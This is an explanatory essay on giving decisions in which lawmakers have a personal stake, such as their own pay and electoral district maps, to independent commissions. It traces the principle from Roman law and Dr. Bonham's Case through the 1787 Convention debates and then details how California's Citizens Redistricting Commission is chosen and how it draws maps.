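# Independent commissions for decisions in which lawmakers are self-interested

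## Why lawmakers' pay and districts are treated as special decisions

Some states and countries give certain public decisions to an independent commission because legislators have a personal stake in the result. The two standard cases are the boundaries of electoral districts and legislators' own pay. Elsewhere, legislators still draw the districts in which they will stand for election and vote on their own salaries. The objection to this is very old, and lawyers usually state it as the Latin maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, "no one should be judge in their own cause".

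### From Roman judges to American legislators

The maxim's main Roman source is a decree from the emperors Valens, Gratian and Valentinian to Gracchus, the prefect of Rome, preserved in Justinian's Code, a sixth-century collection of imperial law. In the translation by Scott (1932), in *The Enactments of Justinian*, nobody may "act as judge in his own case, or interpret the law for himself", because it would be very unjust to let people rule on their own affairs. The decree is dated 378 in Scott's translation and 376 in Yale (1974), *Iudex in Propria Causa*. Yale also finds the idea in the earliest writers on English law, who held that a judgment requires three people, a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge, and that nobody can properly be two of them.

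The English precedent is *Dr. Bonham's Case* of 1610. Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge doctor of medicine, began to practise in London in 1606. The College of Physicians, which held a charter to license the city's doctors, examined him, refused him and fined him £5. He kept practising, told the College's officers that they had no authority over university doctors, and spent seven days in prison on their orders. He sued for false imprisonment and won. Sir Edward Coke, the chief justice, relied mostly on the wording of the charter, but the reason still remembered is that the College's censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties" together, passing sentence, issuing the summons and taking half the fine. Vermeule (2012) points out in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* that the money presumably went into the College's treasury and not to the censors personally. That makes the conflict of interest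 the institution's, and so closer to a party drawing a district map than to a magistrate taking a bribe.

Coke went further and wrote that when an Act of Parliament offends "common right and reason", the common law will control it and adjudge it void. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether he meant it. Orth, in *Did Sir Edward Coke Mean What He Said?* (1999), thinks that he did, but that later events defeated his view. The Civil War and the Revolution of 1688 made Parliament supreme, and in the eighteenth century William Blackstone conceded, with visible discomfort, that if Parliament plainly enacted that a man should judge his own case, no court could stop it. American courts, by contrast, could strike down statutes. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) the Supreme Court, citing Bonham, voided a law that let a judge keep part of the fines he imposed. Whether the maxim binds a legislature therefore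 depends on whether another body has the power to enforce it against the legislature.

James Madison applied the maxim to legislators in *The Federalist 10*, a newspaper essay of November 1787 defending the proposed US Constitution. He argued that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment" in his own case, and that a body of men is even less fit to be judge and party at once. In his view, legislators are both when they pass many kinds of laws. A law on private debts pits creditors against debtors, and whichever side has more votes decides the case. When legislators apportion taxes, the majority saves every extra shilling it makes the minority pay.

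Vermeule calls this use of the maxim at least doubly metaphorical, since voting on a law isn't judging a case and a legislator's interest in most laws is indirect. That objection is reasonable for tariffs, but it is much weaker for pay, because each member who votes for a rise receives it.

Madison thought the parties "are and must be themselves the judges", so his remedy was a large republic rather than an impartial arbiter. A large republic contains so many interests that no single one is likely to command a majority and oppress the rest. This works fairly well for debts and taxes but poorly for salaries, because legislators from creditor and debtor districts draw the same pay. Districting raises a different problem, because Madison relied on the regular vote to defeat any faction smaller than a majority, and district lines determine how votes turn into seats.

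### What a map is worth

Redistricting is the redrawing of electoral district boundaries, which in the United States normally happens after the census every ten years. A gerrymander is a district map drawn to favour a party or protect sitting members. A small example shows how much mapmakers can achieve. Suppose 25 voters, 15 supporting party A and 10 supporting party B, are divided into five districts of five voters, each electing one member by majority.

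| District | First map: A and B voters | Winner | Second map: A and B voters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | A | 5 and 0 | A |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | A | 4 and 1 | A |
| 3 | 3 and 2 | A | 2 and 3 | B |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | A | 2 and 3 | B |
| 5 | 3 and 2 | A | 2 and 3 | B |
| **Seats** | **A 5, B 0** | | **A 2, B 3** | |

Everyone votes the same way under both maps, and every district has the same number of people. The first map spreads out B's supporters so that they lose every district by one vote, which is known as cracking. The second packs nine of A's fifteen supporters into two districts, where most of their votes are surplus, and leaves the other six just short of a majority in the remaining three. Party B then holds 60 per cent of the seats with 40 per cent of the vote. If the legislature draws the districts, that majority also lets Party B draw the next map.

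A legislator can want a map that wins seats for the party and one that keeps their own seat safe, and these aims can conflict. Party A's leaders would favour the first map, which gives the party all five seats, but each of its five members would hold a district by a majority of one. An incumbent worried about losing might prefer a third arrangement, with three districts containing only A's supporters and two containing only B's. Seats then match votes exactly, three to two, and no member of either party faces a real contest. Vermeule's list of possible abuses therefore includes maps that favour incumbents and collusive bipartisan maps, as well as plainly partisan ones. The third arrangement is the hardest to detect from the seat totals, because they look fair.

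### The argument over pay in 1787

The delegates who drafted the US Constitution at Philadelphia had to decide who would pay members of the new Congress, and how much. Under the Articles of Confederation, each state paid its own members of Congress. On 12 June 1787, Madison argued that payment by the states would create "an improper dependence" and that letting members set their own pay was "an indecent thing" that could become dangerous with time, according to his notes for *Tuesday, June 12*. He wanted the Constitution to fix the pay and tie it to the average price of wheat, or a similar commodity, over a reasonable preceding period, so that it could change without a vote. His motion to insert the words "and fixed" passed by eight states to three.

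It lasted only ten days. In the debate that Teaching American History publishes as *Friday, June 22*, Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts warned that writing a sufficiently generous figure into the Constitution would stir up opposition to the whole plan. James Wilson of Pennsylvania added that the sum would have to change with circumstances. Alexander Hamilton also disliked fixed wages, but he objected most strongly to payment by the states, whose governments he expected to be rivals of the national one. "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid," he said. Wilson then proposed that Congress should set its own salaries. Madison replied that members were "too much interested" to do so, and the proposal failed, with two states in favour, seven against and two divided. The delegates also replaced "fixed stipends" with the vague phrase "adequate compensation".

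By August, the draft constitution had the states paying members of Congress after all. In the debate recorded in Teaching American History's *Tuesday, August 14*, Daniel Carroll of Maryland said a state could now tell its members, "If you do not comply with our wishes, we will starve you". Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts noted that state legislatures could turn out senators by cutting their salaries, and that such things had happened. The Convention voted nine states to two to pay members from the national treasury instead.

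The delegates still had to settle the amount. Madison had retreated to asking for an upper and a lower limit. John Dickinson of Delaware suggested that Congress pass an act on its wages once every twelve years. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut proposed five dollars a day "or the present value thereof", an early inflation clause, and lost by nine states to two. Roger Sherman, also of Connecticut, feared that legislators would set their wages too low, not too high, so that a fit man could serve only if he was also rich. Gorham had complained in June that state legislatures kept cutting salaries and so kept the most capable men out of office. If Sherman and Gorham were right, self-interest can bias pay in either direction, and a cap on salaries guards only against pay that is too high.

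The delegates finally agreed that the pay should be "ascertained by law". Congress would set it by statute, subject to the President's veto, which was close to the arrangement that seven states had voted down in June. Nobody who spoke on those three days suggested giving the decision to a separate body. *The Constitutional Law of Official Compensation* (Vermeule 2002) describes a choice between two dangers. An outside paymaster can use salaries to gain control over an institution, and an institution that sets its own pay can overpay itself. The Convention accepted the second danger to avoid the first. The delegates had a conflict of interest too, since some of them expected to sit in the new Congress. Benjamin Franklin, whom Vermeule quotes, worried that lucrative salaries would expose them to the charge of "having carved out places for ourselves".

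### Remedies short of a commission

Delaying a pay change until after an election is one way to weaken legislators' stake in it. In 1789 Madison, then a congressman, proposed that no change in congressional pay should take effect until voters had elected a new House of Representatives. He thought abuse unlikely but saw "a seeming impropriety" in letting any group of men take public money for themselves unchecked. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment and Congressional Compensation Part 4* (2023) traces the proposal's history. Congress sent it to the states along with the future Bill of Rights, but only six of the eleven states needed had ratified it by the end of 1791. Ohio ratified it in 1873 to protest a congressional pay rise. In 1982 Gregory Watson, an undergraduate at the University of Texas, argued in a class paper that the states could still ratify it because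 Congress had set no deadline, and he began a campaign for it. More than thirty legislatures then did so, and it became the Twenty-Seventh Amendment in May 1992.

The amendment, as quoted in Wiki Law School's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, covers any law "varying the compensation" of members, so it delays pay cuts as well as rises. Its effectiveness is doubtful. Vermeule observes that most members of Congress win re-election, so they usually receive the rise they voted for, and that they can still choose a politically safe time to vote. Delay does almost nothing for districts, because lawmakers don't benefit from a favourable map until the next election anyway.

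Tying pay to an index spares lawmakers from voting on each change. Madison proposed wheat as the standard, and Congress adopted another index in the Ethics Reform Act of 1989, which adjusts members' pay automatically for the cost of living. Representative John Boehner challenged those adjustments in court, arguing that they raised pay without an intervening election. The Heritage Foundation's *Congressional Compensation* reports that a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1994 because the first adjustment had waited until after the 1990 election and the seating of a new Congress. Lawmakers still have a stake in the choice of index and starting figure. District boundaries can't be set by a price index. Fixed criteria can narrow the choice of map, but the two maps above both have districts of equal population and produce opposite winners.

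A popular vote leaves the final decision to people who will not collect the salary or hold the seat, though voters have their own interests as taxpayers and party supporters. A salary high enough to attract good candidates may also be too high for voters to approve. This was in effect Gorham's fear in June 1787, since the Constitution itself had to win public approval.

Judges can strike down a decision that breaks a rule, as the Supreme Court did in *Tumey*, but only if they have the authority to apply that rule against the legislature. Blackstone thought English judges had no such authority. A pay rise or district map can also be self-serving without breaking any rule. In Boehner's case, for example, the court considered when the pay adjustments began, but the size of the salary was not for it to judge.

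### Insulated commissions

The remaining option is to move the decision to another body. An insulated commission is a public body that is given a decision because its designers expect its members to lack the stake that lawmakers have in it. Examples include California's citizens commission, which draws the state's electoral districts, and the authority that sets the pay of British members of Parliament. The British authority is also a pay review body, which is any body outside the legislature that recommends or decides legislators' pay.

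The word "expect" is the weak point in that definition because somebody has to appoint the commissioners, write their rules and pay them. Hamilton's remark about paymasters applies to a commission as much as to a congress. Vermeule, who regards the maxim as a half-truth, argues that the drawbacks of impartiality can outweigh its benefits. And if a commission can only advise, the interested legislators still take the final vote.

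A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests that matter morally. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the possibility that some digital minds would have stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has. If humans decide how to share those resources with digital minds, they will have a stake in their own decision.

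## When moving a decision to an impartial body is worth the cost

Legislators have a conflict of interest when they set their own pay, but Vermeule argues that this alone doesn't justify giving the decision to someone else. Everyone else who could decide may also have a stake, in which case moving the decision only changes whose interest prevails. If a less interested body does exist, using it may sacrifice expertise, institutional independence, energy or money, and that loss may exceed the harm from self-dealing. Anyone proposing the move therefore also has to show that another body would do better.

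He first argues that *nemo iudex* has too many exceptions to count as a firm rule. The exceptions to the rule against intentional killing, such as self-defence, are narrow and well defined, but the exceptions to *nemo iudex* take in much of American government. Federal judges decide lawsuits about federal judges' salaries and rule on motions accusing them of bias. Regulatory agencies write rules, investigate suspected breaches and then try the cases they bring. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors, have them charged and then judge them, which is very close to the arrangement Coke condemned in *Dr. Bonham's Case*. The Court reasoned that a ban would invalidate too many procedures that worked well. The fact that these arrangements are common doesn't prove they are wise, but it makes it hard to treat the maxim as a rule that decides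 cases by itself.

### Two ways a conflict can be unavoidable

Some conflicts of interest are logically unavoidable. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), the Supreme Court had to decide whether it could overturn state courts' rulings on federal law. State officials feared that federal judges would rule on the extent of their own power. Justice Joseph Story answered that the final right of decision "must rest somewhere". If federal courts didn't have the last word on their own jurisdiction, state courts would have the last word on theirs. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the general point in 2006 that, unless appeals go on for ever, some person or institution must make the final decision, and so rule on whether its own view is acceptable. Vermeule considers letting Congress and the Supreme Court each interpret the Constitution for itself, with neither able to bind the other. But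 each would still rule on the limits of its own power, so two bodies would be judging themselves instead of one.

This reasoning works for disputes about who has authority, but it applies much less well to legislators who draw their own districts. A commissioner with the final say on a map may also have the final say on some questions about the commission's powers, but need not run for election in any of the districts. Designers can therefore remove the personal stake in a seat, even though someone must still have the final say.

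Vermeule has a different reason for doubting that districting can be impartial. An impartial commission is possible in principle, but politicians have every incentive to prevent or dismantle one. They write its powers and procedures and choose its members, so they can get the map they would have drawn themselves. If the commission turns out to be independent, they can undo it, as Arizona's governor and state senate tried to do in 2011 by removing the chair of the state's commission. Such open confrontations are rare, partly because commissioners avoid provoking politicians who can retaliate. He sees the same pattern in federal agencies and the Supreme Court. Presidents typically control policy at "independent" agencies by the end of their first term, in part through appointments, although when he wrote they could dismiss the members only for cause. The Court follows election results with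 a lag, largely because politicians choose the justices.

Story and Waldron make a claim about what "final" means, so no fact about Arizona could refute it. The claim that politicians will capture commissions is a forecast, and every commission that keeps its independence is evidence against it. Vermeule himself allows that law or norms can sometimes solve the problem, and he leaves open how often and for how long. A commission that stays independent through a single ten-year redistricting cycle can shape five congressional elections, even if politicians capture it afterwards.

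### Persily's defence of legislative mapmaking

Much of this scepticism about districting comes from the election-law scholar Nathaniel Persily's *In Defense of Foxes Guarding Henhouses* (2002), a reply to Samuel Issacharoff which argued that courts should not stop maps that protect incumbents. *Political Process Response*, published in the Harvard Law Review's online forum, describes Persily's article as the field's most famous "but see" citation, the work scholars cite for the contrary view.

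Persily first denied that such maps entrench legislators. He pointed to high turnover in state legislatures and the House of Representatives, frequent changes of party control in state chambers, and a surprising number of congressional districts that were competitive in presidential elections. Probably his best evidence is that incumbents won re-election at similar rates in the House and the Senate. Senators represent whole states, whose borders don't change after a census, so friendly district lines are unlikely to be the main reason that incumbents win. His evidence is weaker on whether maps entrench parties. Individual members can come and go while a map keeps the same party in charge, and national figures on changes of control can hide the states where control never changes.

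He argues against commissions on the grounds that a mapmaker's authority has to come from somewhere. Elected mapmakers almost certainly have a conflict of interest. Appointed ones will be beholden to whoever appointed them, or will at least have been chosen because their intentions were well known. He concludes that truly disinterested institutions are almost impossible to design.

Commissioners can be chosen at random, as some of California's are, so that nobody picks them. But somebody must still decide who may enter the draw, and a person with no ties to any legislator can have strong ties to a party. Cain (2012), in *Redistricting Commissions*, concluded that citizen commissions had gone a long way towards ending legislators' conflict of interest but had not ended partisan suspicion. He thought stricter vetting would never end it, because politicians judge a map by its effects and not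 by how neutral the people who drew it seem.

Appointment also varies more than Persily's choice between elected and appointed mapmakers allows. Cain ranks commissions by their distance from the legislature. Some add a few outsiders to a panel of legislators. Others exclude legislators but let legislative leaders appoint whomever they like, while Arizona makes those leaders choose from a list drawn up by a separate body. Appointers limited to someone else's short list are much less likely to find a loyalist. Voters can also set the founding rules. Arizona's voters created their commission by ballot initiative, and *When Is a Legislature Not a Legislature?* (Persily, Byker and colleagues, 2016) sets out the constitutional arguments for and against it. An initiative keeps politicians from rigging the rules at the start, but it can't guarantee what they will do later.

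Persily also argues, in a passage that Vermeule quotes, that incumbents have "almost unparalleled expertise as to the effect of a given set of lines" and are more sensitive to local concerns. Much of what they know may have been picked up over years in the district and be hard to write down for a commission. Cain, who has worked as a redistricting consultant, partly supports this. He recalls constituents pressing legislators for particular lines, and legislators who were reluctant to refuse because they feared losing votes or donations.

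Commissions can get some of this knowledge from public hearings. A post on Election Law Blog describes voters at public meetings in Pennsylvania explaining what matters to them in redistricting, and argues that districts have histories, industries and traditions that partisan vote totals leave out. But hearings only collect what people can put into words, and organised groups can fill them with their own witnesses. Cain notes that the Democratic Party seems to have sent many local witnesses to California's commission to win better district lines for its incumbents, and that some testimony came from front groups or undisclosed paid lobbyists.

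Even so, a gerrymanderer also needs to know what effect a line will have. A legislator who knows that one street votes differently from the next can use that knowledge to keep a neighbourhood together or to split it, and Persily conceded that gerrymanders sometimes break up communities on purpose. Incumbents' knowledge is therefore a good reason to consult them, but a much weaker reason to let them decide.

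He also thought that protecting incumbents benefited representation and governance. Cato Unbound's *To Fight Gerrymandering, Let Us Continue to Experiment* (2017) answers a similar defence of safe seats by arguing that representatives are agents employed by voters and shouldn't get extra protection from being fired. The essay adds that many jurisdictions already tell mapmakers to move as few voters as possible between censuses, a neutral rule that tends to help incumbents. A commission that follows this rule would preserve some of the continuity of safe seats without trying to protect particular incumbents.

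### What impartiality can cost

The simplest cost is money. In Vermeule's example, a local tennis tournament pays for referees only in the final rounds because hiring one for every match would cost too much. In earlier rounds, the players call the balls that land on their own side. Moving a decision can also mean losing expertise, in courts as well as in redistricting. A judge accused of bias rules on the accusation partly because a replacement wouldn't know the case.

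An outside body can also gain power over the institution it is supposed to regulate, as the delegates of 1787 feared an outside paymaster would. Story similarly argued that each house of Congress should judge its members' elections and qualifications because another body with that power could destroy the legislature's independence.

A less familiar drawback is that an impartial body may do too little, because it lacks the stake that gives people a reason to make the effort. In the seventeenth century, John Locke expected people to punish too harshly in their own cases and to be negligent in other people's. Lack of effort matters most where a body chooses its own workload, as a prosecutor does. It should matter less for district maps, since the law can give a commission one task and a deadline.

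Jennifer Page, in *Many Men Are Good Judges in Their Own Case* (2015), argues more boldly that crime victims can be good judges because they are partial, though she is not answering Vermeule directly. Her evidence comes from restorative justice, in which victims and offenders meet and victims may help decide the sentence. Locke expected victims to want revenge. Page thinks that adversarial trials encourage that wish, and that victims often become more lenient when they hear how the offender came to commit the crime. The offender may learn, for example, that a $50 theft has left an elderly woman feeling unsafe at home. Page admits that self-selection may explain part of the benefit, since the people who agree to such meetings may be those most likely to gain from them.

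Little of this carries over to legislators. A mapmaker can split a town without meeting its residents, and a party that gains from the split has no offender to forgive. Her discussion of safeguards is more useful. She considers setting upper and lower limits on the sentences victims can choose, so that they can use their judgement without imposing wildly different penalties. Madison fell back on the same kind of limits for congressional pay in August 1787.

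The maxim also has defenders, who argue that losers have more reason to accept a decision made by an impartial body, a benefit that Vermeule spends little time on. Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law*, a legal blog post, considers a president who shuts down an investigation into himself because he believes he is innocent. He may be deluding himself, and even if he is right, hardly anyone who doubted him will now be persuaded. By this reasoning, an impartial decider can be worthwhile even when the interested one would have reached the same answer. Redistricting commissions had not gained such acceptance by 2012. Cain found that citizen commissions had not made lawsuits less likely, and that losing parties still had an incentive to seek a better map in court.

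### How much protection to add

Vermeule doesn't think anyone can balance these costs and benefits in the abstract. He instead offers three rules of thumb, which he calls marginalism, optimizing and substitute protections.

Marginalism means asking what one more check would add to those that already exist. Many delegates in 1787 thought that public anger would restrain congressional pay, so further precautions seemed to offer little. Another check adds more when lawmakers draw districts. Voters can punish a pay rise at the next election, but a gerrymander weakens the elections in which they would punish it.

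*The Risks of Impartiality* (Vermeule 2013) calls impartiality "a good to be optimized, not maximized". Optimizing it means stopping when the next precaution would do more harm than good. A state that bars sitting legislators from its commission removes the most direct conflict of interest and loses only a few knowledgeable people. Barring their relatives and staff removes a little more. Barring everyone who has ever worked on or donated to a campaign would exclude a large share of the people who understand elections, for a small further gain in impartiality.

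Other protections can limit self-dealing while leaving the decision with lawmakers. Madison worried that a majority in Congress would expel its opponents, so he proposed requiring a two-thirds vote rather than giving the decision to another body, and the Convention agreed. In redistricting, courts could provide the protection. As *Political Process Response* explains, the legal scholar Theodore Rave would treat legislators somewhat like company directors, who owe duties to the people they serve. Judges would examine whether a map was politically fair, unless the legislature had used an approved safeguard such as an independent commission or a public vote.

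Opposing interests can also check each other. The tennis players have a reason to call balls honestly because a cheated opponent can cheat back, although the calls get worse near the end of the match, when there is less time to retaliate. Green (2023), in *Adversarial Election Administration*, notes that American election administration has always given partisans central roles by design, whereas virtually every other developed democracy requires nonpartisan administrators. New Jersey uses opposing interests to draw its maps. Its commission has equal numbers of Democratic and Republican appointees and a tie-breaking member whose vote both sides must compete for. Even Persily has said that New Jersey's process "isn't a bad system". McCarthy (2013), in *Scholars like Nathaniel Persily Shouldn't Count Out Fair Voting*, quotes that remark with some irritation because no House race there in 2012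 was closer than nine points.

This protection can fail when rivals make a deal. In 2001, California's two parties agreed on a map that kept virtually every seat in the same hands, which protected the parties from each other but did not protect voters. Kang, in *De-Rigging Elections*, quotes a Republican consultant's boast that the plan "basically does away with the need for elections".

### Three questions for any commission

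Vermeule's argument can be turned into three questions to ask about a particular commission.

1. **Is a less interested decider available?** The test is comparative, so a commissioner with some political views may still be a great improvement on a legislator with a seat to lose. Distance from current politics isn't enough, however. The New Deal regulator James Landis objected to moving agencies' cases to the courts because judges would bring the opinions of an earlier generation with them. For redistricting, it helps to ask separately about ties to incumbents and ties to parties, since a commission can be free of one and full of the other.

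2. **What is lost by using it?** The answer depends on what the old decider knew or did that the new one can't, and on whether hearings, staff or a deadline can make up the difference. It also depends on whether a cheaper safeguard, such as a two-thirds vote or a limit on the permitted outcomes, would prevent most of the harm.

3. **Will it last?** Here one should find out who can dismiss the members, cut their budget or rewrite their rules, and whether law or only custom stands in the way. On some federal commissions, custom gives each party an equal number of seats apart from the chair. *Paved in Good Intentions*, a Virginia Law Review article, warns that no law compels a president to nominate members of the minority party. Custom can hold for a long time, all the same. Iowa's legislature may reject the maps that its nonpartisan staff draw, yet Cain reported in 2012 that it had largely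 deferred to them. He couldn't tell whether the procedure deserved the credit or whether Iowa's congenial politics would have made almost any procedure work.

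## How California's citizens commission is chosen and draws maps

California has gone further than most American states in keeping legislators away from district maps. Its Citizens Redistricting Commission has 14 members, none of them appointed by politicians. *Fair Maps in the State of California* (Grose, 2023) is the fullest account of the commission's recent work. Grose, a political scientist, wrote it for the League of Women Voters and Common Cause, which had both campaigned to create the commission. That is a reason to discount his praise somewhat, though he also records much that went wrong.

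### Three ballot measures

Until 2008 the state constitution gave redistricting to the Legislature, and the results could be hard to defend. *How Democrats Fooled California's Redistricting Commission*, a ProPublica investigation from December 2011, includes Bruce Cain's story of drawing an Assembly district for a friend of the governor. Mountains made it impossible to drive across the district, and Cain justified its shape by claiming that it united the state's largest population of endangered condors. The bipartisan map of 2001 caused more lasting resentment. Campaigners told Grose that legislators chose to pass it on 12 September 2001, the day after the terrorist attacks, because few people would notice. They also said that it split Latino and Asian American areas around Los Angeles to make white incumbents safer.

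In November 2008, voters approved Proposition 11, which created the commission and gave it the job of drawing maps for the state Senate, the Assembly and the Board of Equalization, an elected tax body. The proposition's text, held by the LA Law Library, includes the complaint that "politicians are choosing their voters". Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican, strongly backed the measure. Sara Sadhwani, a political scientist who served on the second commission as a Democrat, writes in *Independent Redistricting* (2022) that he knew his party's chances were shrinking as Democrats approached a supermajority in the Legislature. If she is right, Schwarzenegger had an interest in the outcome too, though that doesn't make the reform's rules unfair.

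The measure left congressional districts with the Legislature. In November 2010, Proposition 20 proposed giving those to the commission too. ProPublica counted 35 Democratic politicians who, with their allies, spent $7 million opposing it, but it passed with 61 per cent of the vote. On the same day, voters rejected Proposition 27, which would have abolished the commission. Its sponsors had named it the "Financial Accountability in Redistricting Act", or FAIR Act, according to the text in LA Law Library's *Proposition 27*. The commission drew every state and congressional map after the 2010 and 2020 censuses. In 2025, voters passed Proposition 50, which replaced the commission's congressional map for the elections of 2026 to 2030, according to California State Senate's *History of Redistricting in California*.

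### Choosing 14 people

The State Auditor, whose office is among the least political in state government, runs the selection and opens it to all registered voters. Applicants must have been registered with the same party, or with no party, for five years, and must have voted in two of the last three statewide general elections.

The Auditor then removes applicants with conflicts of interest. The statute, as reproduced in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), disqualifies anyone who in the past ten years has run for or held state or federal office, worked for a party or a candidate's campaign, lobbied, or served as paid legislative staff. It also disqualifies anyone who gave a candidate $2,000 or more, adjusted for inflation, in a single year of that period. Applicants are also excluded if a parent, child, sibling or in-law did any of these things. Small donors and unpaid campaign volunteers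 can still apply.

Commissioners can't hold elected office in California for ten years after their appointment, which prevents them from drawing a promising district and then running in it. For five years, they also can't lobby, take an appointed public office or work for a legislator.

Next, a panel of three auditors reads the applications. The Auditor picks the panel by lot, taking one Democrat, one Republican and one person registered with neither party. Panel members must pass the same conflict tests and may not discuss applicants with legislators. They look for analytical skill, impartiality and an appreciation of the state's diversity. In the 2020 selection, 20,724 people applied and 17,081 met the basic requirements, but only 2,003 completed the full application, which required essays and letters of reference. Far more people dropped out at that step than were excluded by the conflict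 rules. The panel interviewed 120 of the remaining applicants and chose 60 finalists, in three pools of 20: Democrats, Republicans, and everyone else.

Legislators get their only say at this point. The Democratic and Republican leaders of each chamber, four people in all, may each strike two names from each pool. They don't have to give reasons, and the state publishes the strikes as a single list, so the public doesn't know which leader removed whom.

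If the leaders use every strike, 12 of the 20 names in each pool remain. The Auditor then uses bingo balls to draw eight commissioners at random, three from each major-party pool and two from the third. Each remaining Democrat or Republican has a 25 per cent chance of being drawn, compared with about 17 per cent for each remaining candidate in the third pool.

These numbers make it very hard for a party to get a loyalist onto the commission. One party's two leaders can remove at most four of the 20 people in a pool. Suppose the Democrats had got five allies into one of the major-party pools. The Republican leaders could strike four, and the fifth would remain. But if all the other strikes were used, that person would still have only a 25 per cent chance of being drawn, and would then be one commissioner among 14. The Democrats would also have had to fool three auditors of differing affiliations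 to get five allies into the pool. Strikes are better suited to keeping someone out, since a leader who fears a particular finalist can remove that person.

The eight commissioners then choose six more from the names left, two from each pool. Their choice needs five votes, including at least two Democrats, two Republicans and one of the two members from neither major party, so any two commissioners from the same major party can block it. Under the statute, they must consider skills, impartiality and the state's diversity, without applying quotas.

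That last step mattered a great deal in 2020 because the draw had produced no Latino commissioners, although Latinos were almost 40 per cent of the state's population. Grose's figures show how the mix changed at each stage.

| Group | Citizens of voting age | Full applications | 60 finalists | 35 left after strikes | 14 commissioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 31% | 13% | 23% | 20% | 29% |
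| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 15% | 9% | 23% | 26% | 29% |
| Black | 7% | 14% | 15% | 17% | 21% |
| White | 45% | 57% | 33% | 31% | 21% |

(Strikes left 36 finalists, and one withdrew. A small group of Indigenous and other applicants makes up the rest of each column.)

The leaders struck seven of the 14 Latino finalists, a larger share than for any other group. The Schwarzenegger Institute at the University of Southern California also found that strikes had meaningfully cut the number of Latinos in the draw. But strikes probably weren't the main reason that no Latinos were drawn, because a draw of only eight people can miss a large group by chance. If we ignore the division into pools, a random draw of eight from the 35 remaining finalists would include no Latinos about 13 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for a draw from the original 60.

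After heavy public criticism, the first eight commissioners chose four Latino and two Asian American colleagues. Eight of the final 14 were women, the first female majority on any body that had redrawn California's districts. Relative to their share of voting-age citizens, white Californians were the most under-represented group, with three seats when a proportional share would have been about six. The commission was least representative by class, since most members had college or professional degrees and high incomes. Several campaigners blamed the low daily pay, because the job became full-time near the deadline, but the commissioners whom Grose interviewed wanted volunteers motivated by civic duty.

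Screening for impartiality also affects which opinions are represented on the commission. Sadhwani recalls that nearly all the remaining candidates told similar stories of relatives in the other party and disagreements with their own party. She describes the result as "a field of California-style moderates", with neither Trump Republicans nor anti-establishment socialists. Moderates may find it easier to agree on a map, but equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans don't guarantee that the commission represents the full range of views in either party.

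### What the maps must satisfy

The state constitution, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, gives the commission six criteria in order of priority.

1. Districts must comply with the US Constitution. Congressional districts must be as equal in population as practicable, and state districts reasonably equal.
2. They must comply with the federal Voting Rights Act.
3. Each district must be contiguous, meaning that all of it connects.
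4. The map must divide cities, counties, neighbourhoods and "communities of interest" as little as possible.
5. Where practicable, districts should be compact, so that they don't pass over nearby people to reach more distant ones.
6. Where practicable, each Senate district should consist of two whole Assembly districts, and each Board of Equalization district of ten Senate districts.

When two criteria conflict, the commission follows the higher-ranked one. If it can keep a city whole only by drawing an awkwardly shaped district, it does so, because the fourth criterion outranks the fifth. A community of interest is a geographically connected population with common social and economic interests, such as people who share similar living standards or use the same transport. Ties to a party, an incumbent or a candidate do not count.

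The commission also may not consider where any incumbent or candidate lives, or draw a district "for the purpose of favoring or discriminating against" an incumbent, a candidate or a party. Because this second ban covers only purpose, a map that happens to help one party is lawful. Nothing in the list requires seats to match votes or races to be close. In the 25-voter example, either map could pass if the mapmakers drew it to follow towns and neighbourhoods, not to help a party.

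The requirements of the second criterion changed in April 2026 without an amendment. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act lets voters challenge maps that dilute the votes of a racial minority. For decades, as FindLaw explains, they could win by showing a discriminatory result, without proving intent. They had to show, among other things, that a cohesive white majority usually defeated the minority's candidates. States often responded by drawing districts in which the minority group formed a majority.

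In *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court struck down one such district by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), the Court held that Section 2, under the Court's revised standards, had not required Louisiana to create a second district of this kind, so the state had committed an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026) predicts that discrimination claims will become significantly harder to win. Stanford Law School's commentary *Bang, Bang, Bang* objects that Congress had written the results test into the text of the Act in 1982.

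California's constitution simply refers to the federal Act, so its second criterion now requires less than it did when the commission last drew maps. The first criterion may even forbid some districts that commissioners would once have thought the second required. In 2021 the commission broke up a Los Angeles district that was more than 85 per cent Latino to create two with Latino majorities, and it divided San Jose among four congressional districts partly to make room for a new Latino one. It will need stronger legal grounds to draw districts like these in 2031.

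Minority neighbourhoods can still ask for protection as communities of interest. But communities of interest rank fourth among the criteria, alongside cities and counties, and the neighbourhoods must show shared social and economic interests, not race alone. Before the ruling, Grose recommended that the state write its own protection against vote dilution into law. Such a law couldn't authorise anything the federal Constitution forbids, so it is unclear how much protection it could now restore.

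To approve a map, the commission needs nine of its 14 votes, including at least three from the five Democrats, three from the five Republicans and three from the four other members. Two groups therefore cannot pass a map without support from the third. Three Democrats or three Republicans can block a map, as can two of the other members.

Opponents of the commission predicted that this rule would produce deadlock. If the commission ever deadlocks, the California Supreme Court appoints outside experts, called special masters, to draw the map under the same criteria, so neither party can send the map back to the Legislature by refusing to agree. The court also appoints special masters if voters reject a map in a referendum.

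### The rounds of 2011 and 2021

Both commissions finished on time and with broad agreement. The figures below come mainly from Grose. The first round's applicant figures and dates come from the commission's own summary, *2010 CA Citizens Redistricting Commission*.

| | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial applicants | about 30,000 | 20,724 |
| Public meetings | 104 | 196 |
| Public comments | 22,000 | 36,280 |
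| Time from census data to final maps | just over 5 months | about 3 months |
| Vote on the congressional map | 12 to 2 | 14 to 0 |
| Vote on the state legislative maps | 13 to 1 | 14 to 0 |
| Lawsuits over the maps | two, both unsuccessful | none by the deadline |

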